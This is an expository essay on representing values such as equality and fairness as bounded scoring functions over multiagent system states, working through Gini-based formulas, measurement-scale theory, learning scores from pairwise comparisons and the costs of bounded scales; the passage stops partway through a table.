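# Formalising values as bounded scoring functions over system states

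## Scoring the states of a system by a value: the basic definition

Researchers who study multiagent systems, in which many software agents or people act in a shared environment, sometimes write a value such as equality or fairness as a mathematical function. The function takes a full description of the system at one moment and returns a number between −1 and +1. A number near +1 means that the system at that moment promotes the value, a number near −1 means that it opposes the value, and zero is neutral. A designer can use the function to compare sets of rules by scoring the situations they lead to.

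Four people could share 100 units of wealth so that they hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, or so that one person holds all 100 and the other three hold nothing. Anyone who cares about equality will rank the first distribution above the second. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) scores equality by rescaling the Gini index of wealth inequality, which gives the first distribution +0.5 and the second −0.5. Besides ranking the distributions, these scores imply that there is a neutral level of inequality and that the two distributions lie equally far from it on opposite sides.

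### States, actions and transitions

Montes and Sierra describe the world as a labelled transition system. S is the set of states the world can be in, A contains the actions that can change it, and T contains the possible transitions. Each transition links a state, an action and the state that the action produces. A state contains all the information about the system at one moment. Each action is a joint action, meaning everything that all the agents do at that step. A path is a chain of transitions from the initial state, and its outcome is the last state on it.

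*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who has x units of money and receives a salary. The new state is x plus the salary. In a country with a 20% income tax, the same event leads instead to x plus 0.8 times the salary. The tax is a norm, meaning a rule imposed on the system that changes which transitions occur.

The main example in Montes and Sierra is a simulated society of 200 agents, each starting with a random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step the agents pay part of their wealth into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the money flows back to them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. A state of this society gives each agent's current wealth and which fifth of the population it belongs to by wealth.

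The list of variables doesn't record who paid, who got caught or how anyone came by their money. Strictly, it doesn't identify the evaders either, although the fairness score depends on where they end up. This causes no problem because the same ten agents evade throughout. Still, a function of states must give the same score to any two states that agree on every listed variable, so the choice of variables already limits which values anyone can express.

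### The definition

Given such a world and a value v, Montes and Sierra define the semantics of v as a function

f : S → [−1, 1]

where a score of about −1 indicates that the state strongly opposes the value, about 0 that it is neutral, and about +1 that it strongly promotes the value. "Scoring function" is a plainer name for the same thing.

The definition gives a meaning to only three points on the scale. It doesn't specify whether a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 is as serious as a fall from 0.1 to −0.1, and it doesn't require any state to reach either end. Montes and Sierra bound the range so that they can compare scores for different values, and they choose 1 as the limit for convenience.

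The function is also specific to one system. A formula over 200 holdings of wealth can't be applied to a hospital or a household. The designer defines the function, and the agents inside the system need not share it or have access to it. Montes and Sierra count this as an advantage, since whoever runs a platform often can't inspect the agents that use it. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier approaches for treating values as labels on actions or states instead of as part of how agents reason. This criticism seems to apply to the 2022 definition too.

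### From pairs of states to single states

The interval from −1 to +1 first appeared in a definition that compares two states. In work dating from 2019, Sierra and colleagues defined a value-based preference as a function that takes two states s and s′, an agent and a value, and returns how much the agent prefers s′ to s with respect to that value. A positive number means that the agent prefers s′, a negative number that it prefers s, and 0 that it is indifferent. The meaning of 0 is clear in this definition because it doesn't depend on deciding which states are neutral in themselves.

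Their test case is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The state is the pair of totals the players have accumulated. For a player who wants only equality, they measure inequality as the gap between the totals divided by the larger total. The preference is the drop in inequality from s to s′. If the totals go from (6, 6) to (15, 6), inequality rises from 0 to 0.6 and the preference is −0.6. Here the pairwise function is the difference between two single-state scores.

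The score for a pair of states need not be the difference between two single-state scores. For a player who also cares about personal gain, the same paper multiplies the player's relative gain by the equality of the later state. For the first player, the move from (6, 6) to (15, 6) scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the reverse move scores −0.6 × 1 = −0.6. (The reverse move can't occur in this game, because totals never fall, but the function covers every pair of states.) No assignment of scores to single states can have a difference of 0.24 in one direction and −0.6 in the other. The pairwise definition is therefore strictly more general, because it can express an attitude to a change that doesn't reduce to attitudes to its two endpoints.

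Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, used the same game and kept the pairwise definition, but their formula for equality depends only on the later state. The results look odd when read as preferences. The move from (6, 6) to (15, 6) now scores about +0.14 although equality has fallen, because totals of 15 and 6 still count as more equal than not. A move from (6, 6) to (12, 12) scores +1, although both states are perfectly equal and the definition suggests a score of 0. Montes and Sierra explain that the game starts from perfect equality, so it is more helpful to track the disparity that develops than to compare consecutive states. That is a sensible reason for scoring states, and their formula already scored a single state in all but notation. The 2022 definition dropped both the earlier state and the agent.

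*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) still uses the pairwise version, with the same bounds but the opposite sign, so a positive number means the first state of the pair is preferred.

### What the definition assumes about values

Turning a word like "equality" into a function of states relies on a view of what values are, which both groups of authors take from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz's *Understanding values* (2022) attributes six features to all values. They are beliefs bound up with feeling, they refer to desirable goals, and they transcend particular actions and situations, which sets them apart from norms and attitudes. They also serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. People order them by importance, and the relative importance of competing values guides what people do. Schwartz's theory identifies ten basic values, including universalism,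 security, tradition and power, which he thinks are likely to be universal because they help people meet biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going. Equality and fairness are not among the ten, but the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives both as examples when it explains that values refer to desirable goals.

Montes and Sierra adopt four of the six features, leaving out the link with feeling and the ordering by importance. They add their own step, grounding, which gives a value a concrete goal in each context. Equality, for example, may mean an effective redistribution of wealth in tax policy and an even split of the chores between partners at home. The scoring function measures how close a state comes to the goal. They formalise the goal rather than the abstract value because the goal can be checked against the facts.

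Schwartz's psychology is good support for the claim that values work as standards, but it offers much less support for scoring states numerically. He studies what motivates people and how they rank their values against each other, and a standard can sort situations into better and worse without fixing how much better or worse they are.

The second big assumption is consequentialism. Sierra and colleagues hold that the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of the actions that accord with it, so they assess an action by the state it leads to. They note that this eventually commits them to commensurable values, which can be measured against each other, but not to any particular way of combining them. Their other assumptions are narrower. They assume that norms exist to encourage some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, and that the setting is a regulated online system.

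Montes and Sierra contrast their approach with earlier work by Serramià and colleagues, in which, as they describe it, a function supplied in advance specifies which values each norm supports. In Montes and Sierra's consequentialist approach, the designer has to run the system to find out. This is an advantage because a simulation can show that a rule doesn't have the effect the designer expected. However, the same distribution of wealth gets the same score whether it came about by gift or by theft, which anyone who thinks that rights or procedures matter in themselves will find hard to accept.

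### What kind of number is a score?

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to the numbers leave the scale as useful as before. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any change that preserves the order is allowed, because the numbers convey only order. On an interval scale, one can also compare differences. His example is temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, where an equation of the form x′ = ax + b converts one to the other. The zero is a convention, so it is meaningless to call one reading twice another. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, and the only permitted change is multiplication by a constant. The type of scale determines which statistics make sense. A median suits ordinal data, but a mean requires at least an interval scale.

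Any scoring function yields an ordinal scale. Giving every state a number assumes that any two states are comparable with respect to the value and that the comparisons are transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the first assumption is doubtful when the options are very unlike each other. Its example is that it isn't obvious that one can compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Comparability is easier to accept for a single value in a single system.

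The 2022 definition guarantees only an ordinal scale. Cubing every score preserves the order of the states, leaves −1, 0 and +1 unchanged, and keeps every score within the bounds, so the new function also satisfies the definition. But cubing can change which option has the higher average score. A state that scores 0.4 for certain is better than an even chance of a state at 0.9 or a state at −0.2, which averages 0.35. After cubing, the certain state scores 0.064 and the gamble averages about 0.36. This matters because Montes and Sierra go on to judge norms by expected scores, which assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful.

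Economics has a standard way to give such distances a meaning, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, then Bangkok scores 3/4. Their general theorem assumes that a person can compare all lotteries (completeness) and that the person's preferences never go in circles (transitivity). It also assumes that, for any option ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good (continuity), and that mixing the same third option into two lotteries in the same proportion never changes the preference between them (independence). Under these assumptions, there is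 a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the person does. The function is unique up to a positive affine map, meaning that u can be replaced only by au + b, with a greater than 0, so this kind of utility is an interval scale. The theorem doesn't make any level of utility neutral, since b can move the zero anywhere.

One could build a score for equality this way, by asking a judge who considers only equality to compare gambles between distributions of wealth, but Montes and Sierra don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes between taking preferences as basic and deriving utility from them, and taking utility as basic and letting it determine preferences. A scoring function written by a designer takes the second approach, and the distances between its scores are only as meaningful as the reasons for choosing that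 formula over its cube, which would rank the states in the same order. Treating 0 as neutral needs a separate justification, because the zero point of an interval scale is arbitrary.

### Scores, overall utility and value functions

A score for one value measures how well a state satisfies that value, not how good the state is overall. In the tax society, a state where all 200 agents hold 1 unit each scores +1 for equality, and so does a state where they all hold 50 units each. Almost everyone would prefer the second state, but the two differ only in prosperity, which an equality score should not measure.

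Later work builds this separation into the formalism. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), each value has its own function, and a further function, which may differ between agents, combines the results into each agent's overall ordering. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same two layers. Its scores are unbounded real numbers. For travellers choosing a route, for example, the efficiency score can be the negative of the travel time. The bounds are therefore a feature of Montes and Sierra's version, and an unbounded function can also represent a value.

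The terminology also clashes with that of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In that field, the "value function" of a state is the total reward the program can expect from that state onwards, given how it chooses its actions. This forecast changes when the program's behaviour changes. A scoring function in Montes and Sierra's sense concerns the state as it is now, so its closer counterpart in reinforcement learning is the reward. For example, a society in which everyone holds the same wealth scores +1 for equality even if its rules will make one agent rich at the next step, whereas a value function built on rewards for equality would already be lower because of that coming change.

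## Turning an abstract value into a formula

The definition of a scoring function does not specify which function a designer should use for a given value. To turn "equality" into a formula, the designer makes four choices. The designer first fixes the context, because equality in a tax system is a different goal from equality in a household. The designer then picks the features of the state that bear on the value and chooses an indicator, a single quantity that a program can compute from those features. Finally, the designer chooses how to convert the indicator to the range from −1 to +1.

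Montes and Sierra make the conversion with an affine map. If q is the indicator, w its worst level and b its best level, the map is

f = 2(q − w)/(b − w) − 1

so the worst level scores −1 and the best scores +1. Four of their formulas fit this pattern, two from the tax society and two from the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Value and setting | Indicator | Worst level | Best level | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
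| Equality among 200 taxpayers | Gini index G of wealth | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2G |
| Equality between two players | Gini index G of total winnings | 1/2 | 0 | 1 − 4G |
| Fairness among 200 taxpayers | Share P of tax evaders who are in the poorest fifth | 0 | 1 | 2P − 1 |
| Personal gain for one of two players | Payoff r in the latest round | 0 | 9 | 2r/9 − 1 |

The algebra is trivial. Nearly everything that matters happens in the choice of the indicator and of its worst and best levels.

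### Equality as a low Gini index

In the tax society, Montes and Sierra take equality to mean economic equality and measure it with the Gini index, which compares every agent's wealth with every other agent's:

G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the wealth of agent i, n is the number of agents, x̄ is their average wealth, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of agents. The index is 0 when everyone holds the same amount.

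If the four people who share 100 units hold 10, 20, 30 and 40, the six pairs differ by 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, which adds up to 100. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 200. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800. This gives G = 0.25 and a score of 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If one person holds all 100 units, three pairs differ by 100 and the other three do not differ, so G = 600/800 = 0.75 and the score is −0.5.

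That distribution is the most unequal possible among four people, yet it scores −0.5 and not −1. The highest possible Gini index for n people is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 for four people and 0.995 for 200. The lowest possible score in the tax society is therefore −0.99, and the gap hardly matters. With two people the maximum is 1/2, so 1 − 2G would never fall below 0, and a game in which one player had won everything would count as neutral. This is why Montes and Sierra used 1 − 4G for the prisoner's dilemma. The same correction for four people gives 1 − 8G/3, which lowers the score of the 10-20-30-40 distribution from 0.5 to about 0.33. Choosing between the corrected and uncorrected formulas means deciding whether −1 stands for the worst outcome possible in this particular system or in a very large one.

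Choosing this index also settles several debatable questions about equality, including whether gaps count in absolute or relative terms. The index measures gaps relative to the average, so if all four people receive 10 extra units, G falls to about 0.18 and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.64, even though every gap between them stays the same.

The choice of inequality measure also determines how much a transfer counts at different points in the distribution. If the person with 20 units gives 4 to the person with 10, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.54. If instead the person with 40 gives 4 to the person with 30, the score also rises to 0.54. Under the Gini index, the effect of a transfer of a given size depends on how many people rank between giver and receiver, not on how poor either of them is. A transfer of 4 units from the richest person to the poorest, with two people in between, raises the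 score to 0.62. Many people would say that the first transfer does more for equality than the second because it helps the poorest member of the group. Other measures of inequality weigh these transfers differently, so a designer who picks the Gini index because it is well known is also making an unstated judgement about which transfers matter most.

When nobody owns anything, everyone is equal, but the index is also undefined because the average is 0. The prisoner's dilemma starts in that state, with both totals at 0. Montes and Sierra avoid the problem because they only score the state after each round, and every round gives at least one player something.

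### Fairness as the punishment of tax evaders

Montes and Sierra take fairness to mean that the system should punish agents who evade tax. The indicator P is the share of evaders who are in the poorest fifth of the population when the simulation ends, and the score is 2P − 1. With ten evaders, the score is 0.6 if eight are in the poorest fifth, 0 if five are, and −0.6 if two are. Only eleven scores are possible in that case, in steps of 0.2.

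This is a narrow reading of fairness. People who argue about fair taxation usually argue about how to divide the burden among those who pay, but this formula uses the honest agents only as a comparison group for ranking the evaders' wealth. If every honest agent lost half of their wealth, the state would still score +1 as long as all ten evaders were among the 40 poorest agents.

Even as a measure of punishment, the indicator is rough, because it uses an evader's wealth rank and ignores the amount of wealth. If every honest agent holds 50 units and every evader holds 49, fairness is at its maximum, the same as if the evaders held nothing. An evader in the second-poorest fifth counts as unpunished, just like one in the richest fifth. And since agents start with random wealth, an evader who started poor and never got caught can count as punished.

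The fairness function uses fifths because each state already records which fifth of the population an agent belongs to. The model needs that variable because tax rates and repayments differ from one fifth to the next. With ten tax bands instead of five, the poorest band would have 20 places, so an evader who ranked thirtieth from the bottom would count as unpunished, although nobody's wealth had changed. This reuse of a variable follows from the order of work that Montes and Sierra recommend. The designer first lists the variables of the state, then writes the norms, and only then defines the values, so the variables already available for measuring a value are those chosen for the rules.

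The score can reach +1 because the poorest fifth has 40 places, enough for all ten evaders. With 50 evaders, P could not exceed 0.8 and the score could not exceed 0.6. Montes and Sierra note that the function would then need modification to keep its maximum at 1. Dividing P by the largest share of evaders that can fit in the poorest fifth would restore that maximum.

### Personal gain as a ranking of payoffs

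In the prisoner's dilemma that Montes and Sierra use, each player receives 6 points when both cooperate and 3 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other player gets 0. Montes and Sierra score personal gain by ranking the four possible payoffs and spacing them equally from −1 to 1. Payoffs of 0, 3, 6 and 9 therefore score −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, so none has the neutral score of 0.

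They give two reasons. They want the score to reflect greed, so it depends only on the immediate gain, not on how rich the player already is or how the other player is doing. They also want functions that are less sensitive to the exact numbers in the payoff table than those in the earlier work with Osman and others.

Ranking payoffs of 0, 3, 6 and 9 gives the same four scores as the affine map 2r/9 − 1, because the payoffs are evenly spaced. With payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, ranking would still give −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, whereas an affine map would give −1, −0.6, 0.2 and 1. Suppose one player gets 5 points in five rounds and nothing in five others, and a second player gets 1 point in five rounds and 3 in five others. Both average 0 under the ranking rule, although the first has won 25 points and the second 20. A function that doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs can't fully track gain,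 which it is meant to measure.

Personal gain also shows how the choice of state variables can rule out a formula. The state of this game is the pair of total payoffs. Two rounds can produce totals of 15 for the first player and 6 for the second in two ways. If both players cooperate and the first then exploits the second, the first player's latest payoff is 9 and the score is 1. If the same rounds happen in the opposite order, the latest payoff is 6 and the score is 1/3. The state is the same in both cases, so the function works under the older pairwise definition but would satisfy the 2022 definition only if the state also recorded the latest payoff.

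### From fairness to checkable properties

The formulas for the tax society and the game go directly from a word to a number. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) propose also writing down the meanings in between. They represent a value as a taxonomy, a diagram whose arrows lead from general concepts to more specific ones. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", and others are properties, which are statements a program can check in a given state of the system. They allow properties only at the ends of branches, because they think it odd for a concrete test to be more general than an abstract concept. A concept may sit under several others, as "equal treatment" does under both "social justice" and "equality".

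The main example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. When the developers discussed it with an association of single parents in Barcelona, they learned that fairness there meant balanced give and take. Members didn't want anyone to keep asking for help without ever offering it. The developers later considered the app for a community that supports older people, where this rule made no sense because the older members are expected to ask for help but not to give it. Fairness there meant that the volunteers should share the work evenly.

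Both meanings appear in the taxonomy. One branch runs from fairness through reciprocity to balanced give and take, and another runs from fairness through fair treatment to a balanced division of labour. Osman and d'Inverno add a third meaning, fitting reward, on the grounds that some tasks are more demanding than others. Fitting reward has no property attached to it yet, so it can't influence any score.

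Every node also has an importance, between −1 and 1 in this example, and the importance of a general concept is the average of the importances directly below it. A community adapts the taxonomy to its own context by changing these numbers. Here, the community for older people assigns an importance of 0 to the properties for give-and-take and 0.9 to the property for an even workload. After seeing the new meaning, the single parents decide that they care about both, at 0.8 and 0.7.

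A taxonomy therefore records meanings that a bare formula would hide, so someone who disagrees with the score can find the step they object to. A single concept, such as balanced give and take, can lead to different tests. A program could compare a member's requests with the number of times the member was chosen to help, or with the number of times the member offered. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that begins with the first test, then finds that some people volunteer repeatedly but are never chosen, and so lose the right to ask for help. The community adds the second test to fix this.

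### Degrees of satisfaction, and a formula that runs backwards

A property is either true or false, so Osman and d'Inverno also define how far a system satisfies it. For an even workload, let Δ be the distance between the actual distribution of tasks over volunteers and a perfectly even one, and let ε be the largest distance that still counts as even. The degree of satisfaction is

1 − Δ/ε if Δ is below ε, and −(Δ − ε)/(Δmax − ε) otherwise

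where Δmax is the largest distance the designer allows for. With ε = 0.2 and Δmax = 1, a distance of 0.1 scores 0.5, a distance of 0.2 scores 0, and a distance of 0.6 scores −0.5. This map consists of two straight pieces with a bend at the threshold. A change of 0.1 in the distance moves the score by 0.5 on the good side and by only 0.125 on the bad side. The designer has to supply the threshold and the maximum, and together they determine how serious each departure from evenness looks.

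The formula for balanced give and take reverses the requirement it is meant to express. The prose says that members shouldn't ask for more help than they give. The printed property requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be greater than 1, which is true of exactly the people who ask for more than they give. The degree of satisfaction has the same error. With R for the ratio and 5 as its maximum, the formula gives (R − 1)/4 when R is above 1 and R − 1 otherwise. A member with ten requests and two offers therefore gets the top score of +1, while one with two requests and ten offers gets −0.8. The shorter conference version, Osman and d'Inverno's *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024), contains the same ratio.

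Inverting the fraction corrects the direction of the score, but a member who gives exactly as much as they ask for still has a ratio of 1 and so scores 0. The concept is called "balanced give and take", yet the formula makes perfect balance neutral and gives the highest score to someone who gives far more than they take. If balance is the ideal, the score should be highest at a ratio of 1. The taxonomy doesn't show whether the single parents meant balance or generosity, in which case the label is wrong.

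Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to discuss the abstract concepts and engineers to write the properties. This is practical because few members of a mutual-aid group want to write formulas, but it also means that a mistake like the reversed ratio appears in the properties, which the stakeholders never look at. Testing the function on a handful of imaginary members and showing the stakeholders the scores would reveal the mistake at once.

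The community's overall score is the average of each property's degree of satisfaction multiplied by its importance. In the paper's example, the community satisfies give and take to degree 0.5, with importance 1, and the even workload to degree 0.9, with importance 0.5, so its score is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. Because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by the sum of their importances, a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score 0.75, which a reader who takes +1 to mean full alignment would misjudge. An ordinary weighted average would give 0.63 for the example and 1 for the perfect case.

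### Learning a function from comparisons

Writing a formula forces someone to state exactly what a value means. It is often easier to look at two cases and decide which of them is fairer, and a program can fit a scoring function to a large number of such judgements. The usual tool is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If options A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the model gives the probability that a judge prefers A to B as

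p = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Learning adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the judges' choices.

Since the predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, adding 0.3 to every score leaves them unchanged. We therefore can't tell from comparisons alone which states are neutral. Bounding the scores between −1 and +1 also limits the gap to 2, so the model can never assign more than a 0.88 chance that a judge ranks perfect equality above one person owning everything, though any sensible judge would do so every time. To raise this limit, a designer can multiply the gap by a constant before applying the formula, or let the scores range over all real numbers.

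When the data are simple choices, the model estimates how much better one state is from how often people disagree or change their minds. If judges prefer A to B seven times out of ten, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.85. If they prefer A every time, the fit keeps improving as the scores move further apart, so the comparison shows only that A is better. Estimating the gap from disagreement is reasonable if hesitation reflects a small difference in value, but less reasonable if people hesitate because they don't understand the question.

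Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask for richer data in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and they assume that the score of a trajectory is the sum of the scores of its steps. For each pair, the program receives a number y between 0 and 1 that expresses how much more one trajectory accords with the value than the other. They use the Bradley-Terry formula to define y, but they read it as the strength of a preference and not as a probability. A neural network then learns the step scores by minimising the average over all pairs of

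−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where p is what the formula gives for the network's current scores. For each pair this quantity is smallest when p equals y.

The paper proves that if p equals y for a pair, the gap between the two learned scores must equal the true gap. If a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, every learned score then differs from the true score by the same constant. The learned function therefore gets the order and the distances right but leaves the zero point undetermined. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true function and that training reaches its minimum.

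That result is strong, but it depends on accurate values of y. When nobody can supply them, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each trajectory on a scale from 1 to some maximum and putting the ratings into the formula. The distances then depend on the rating scale. On a five-point scale, ratings of 5 and 3 give y = 0.88. On a nine-point scale, someone with the same opinion would answer 9 and 5, which gives 0.98. The order of the trajectories stays the same, but a network trained on the nine-point ratings learns a difference twice as large.

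The paper uses comparisons to learn what each value means, and inverse reinforcement learning to find out how much weight a particular agent gives to each value. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. The paper argues that this is not enough to learn the values themselves, because behaviour shows only which action the agent ranks first. If an agent always picks action a over b and c, any function that ranks a highest explains the data, including functions that get the order of b and c wrong.

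### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test the method in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter at a fire in a tall building chooses among actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The 1,200 states describe things like the intensity of the fire and the firefighter's health. The two values are professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving lives even at great risk. Evacuating people from a fierce fire with little knowledge of the building scores well for proximity but may score badly for professionalism. A table of rules defines the true functions by giving each step a number from −1 to 1 for each value.

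The network learned from 10,000 comparisons, drawn from 9,000 trajectories of 50 steps each. On 1,000 new pairs, the learned function ranked the two trajectories in the same order as the true function in 98.7% of cases for proximity and 99.5% for professionalism.

The second simulation uses part of the Shanghai road network, with 714 road segments. Drivers care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency, for which the true scores are the negatives of fuel consumption, a comfort cost and travel time. After 7,000 comparisons, the learned functions ranked every test pair correctly. The task was easy, though, because the program receives fuel consumption, comfort cost and travel time as its three inputs and only has to match each value to its input. Another theorem in the paper shows that four well-chosen trajectories would be enough to learn a linear function (a weighted sum) of three inputs.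 The firefighter case is the better test because its scores follow rules that depend on the circumstances.

In both simulations, the things that the method compares can score outside the range −1 to +1, since the definition allows any real number. In the firefighter case, the network's last layer keeps each step's score within that range, but the scores are then added over 50 steps. Firefighters who cared only about professionalism produced trajectories that averaged 4.9 for that value and 2.9 for proximity. Because all these trajectories have the same length, adding a constant to every step's score would not change any comparison. The learned step scores are still close to the true ones, including where zero falls. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the output layer, which has the same limits as the true scores. With real people, a designer wouldn't know those limits in advance.

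For the second task, they simulated agents who weigh the values differently and tried to recover the weights from the agents' actions. This worked almost perfectly for the firefighters. For an agent with weights of 0.2 for professionalism and 0.8 for proximity, the estimates were 0.201 and 0.800, and the resulting function predicted the agent's preferences between random trajectories in more than 99% of cases. However, the program was given the exact probability of each agent taking each action in each state, which in practice it would have to estimate from a limited number of observations.

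For the drivers, the learned weights reproduced every agent's choice of route, but some of the weights were wrong. One agent's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 1/3 for comfort and 2/3 for efficiency, but the program learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so drivers who want to save time often choose the same routes as drivers who want to save fuel. The wrong weights still predicted 95% of that agent's preferences between random routes, but anyone who read them as a description of the driver would wrongly conclude that the driver cared about the environment.

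In both simulations, the researchers generated the comparisons from a known function, so there was a correct answer for the network to find. With human judges, there might not be one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in the system understands each value in roughly the same way, which they find plausible for some values in medicine. They say this assumption can fail for fairness, an example they take from Osman and d'Inverno. If half of the judges reward balanced give and take and the other half reward an even workload, the network will fit a compromise that may not match what any judge means by fairness.

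## What a bounded scale does and what it costs

Montes and Sierra keep every score between −1 and +1 because they think that, without bounds, it would be hard to establish which of two values a designer is pursuing more aggressively. Their own results provide a test of this. The best tax rules they found for equality score 0.95 on average, and the best rules for fairness score 0.93, but the society starts from different scores for the two values. Wealth is initially spread uniformly between 0 and 100, which gives a Gini index of about 1/3 and an equality score of about 0.33. About two of the ten evaders start in the poorest fifth by chance, so fairness starts at about −0.6. Although the final scores are nearly equal, the best rules for fairness raise their score by about 1.5, while the best rules for equality raise theirs by only about 0.6.

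Because the scores are bounded, we can see how close each one is to its maximum, but not whether a step of 0.1 in equality is as large as a step of 0.1 in fairness. Until we know that, we can't tell from the scores which value the designer is pursuing harder.

### Straight and curved rescaling

If an indicator q has a lowest and a highest level, an affine map f = aq + c can fit it between −1 and +1 without changing which option is best on average. The same formula converts the average of q into the average score, so when a is positive, the option with the higher average indicator also has the higher average score. For the Gini index a is negative, and the option with the lowest average index scores highest. For example, if one set of rules leads to an index of 0.2 or 0.6 with equal chances and another always leads to 0.35, the average indices are 0.4 and 0.35. With f = 1 − 2q, the expected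 scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the second set has both the lower average index and the higher expected score.

Wealth and lives saved have no upper limit, so no affine map can fit them into a bounded range. The designer has to distort the distances between some levels. One way is clipping, which gives the top score to every level at or above a cap. This preserves distances below the cap but erases all differences above it. With a cap of 1,000 lives, a rescue that saves 1,000 people gets the same score as one that saves a million.

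The other way is a curve such as x/(1+x), which gives 0 for 0, 0.5 for 1 and 0.75 for 3, and approaches 1 without reaching it. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 would make the scale run from −1 to +1 without changing any ranking. The curve keeps every state in order, but it can reverse a choice between gambles. Saving one person for certain scores 0.5. An even chance of saving three people or nobody scores half of 0.75, or 0.375. The certain rescue scores higher, although the gamble saves 1.5 people on average.

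That result depends on the unit. A more general curve is x/(k+x), where k is the level that scores 0.5. The certain rescue wins if k is below 3, and the gamble wins if k is above 3. With k = 100, for example, the certain rescue scores 0.0099 and the gamble 0.0146. The idea of saving lives does not determine k, so a designer who picks a curve only to keep the scores within bounds is also deciding which risks are worth taking.

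### Small chances of vast outcomes

Even quantities with no natural limit can be worth scoring on a bounded scale. Suppose a donor can either save one person for certain or give the money to a stranger who promises to use it to save a trillion people. The donor thinks the promise has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. Accepting it would then save 1,000 people on average, so a donor who maximises the average number of lives saved should accept. If the donor is more sceptical, the stranger can promise to save more people.

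Bounds stop this escalation. On a scale from −1 to +1, changing what happens with probability p can change the expected score by at most 2p. A one-in-a-billion chance can therefore change it by at most two billionths, however large the promised outcome.

The St Petersburg game, a standard puzzle in decision theory, has the same structure. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 units if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the average prize, so the average is infinite, and a player who maximises it should pay any finite price to play. With the curve x/(1+x), the game's average score is about 0.76, the same as the score of a guaranteed prize of about 3.2 units.

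But the protection weakens as the scale gets better at telling large disasters apart. If the designer sets k at 10 billion lives for this purpose, saving one person raises the score on the −1 to +1 scale by about 0.2 billionths. The stranger's promise is then worth about 2 billionths, ten times as much, so the donor should accept it after all. Larger promises can no longer add much, but a very small probability still decides the choice.

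A bounded scale also leads to strange choices near its ceiling. Under x/(1+x), a state with x = 99 scores 0.99, so no improvement can add more than 0.01. Anyone who maximises the expected score will turn down every gamble with more than a 1% chance of falling to 0, even if the other outcome is a million times better than the present state. It's hard to believe that no gain could justify a 2% risk, though some caution is reasonable for someone with a lot to lose.

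Which option scores higher can also depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. If the score is x/(1+x), where x is the number of people who are safe, and no one is safe yet, saving one person for certain scores higher than an even chance of saving three. If 99 other people are already safe and the two options are unchanged, the certain rescue brings the total to 100 and the score to 0.99010. The gamble brings the total to 102 or leaves it at 99, for an average score of 0.99015, so the gamble now scores higher.

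Equality, as Montes and Sierra measure it, avoids these problems because it has a natural maximum, reached when everyone holds the same amount. For wealth or lives saved, the designer has to choose between an unbounded scale, on which a large enough promised gain can always outweigh any other outcome, and a bounded one, on which even large gains eventually add almost nothing to the score.

### Equal ranges and the exchange rate between values

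Suppose two states score 8 and 4 on an indicator A, where higher is better. They score 0 and 0.5 on a second value B, which the designer has already scaled. The designer rescales A to run from −1 to +1 and adds the two scores.

| | First state | Second state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level of A | 8 | 4 |
| Score for B | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum if A can run from 0 to 10 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 |
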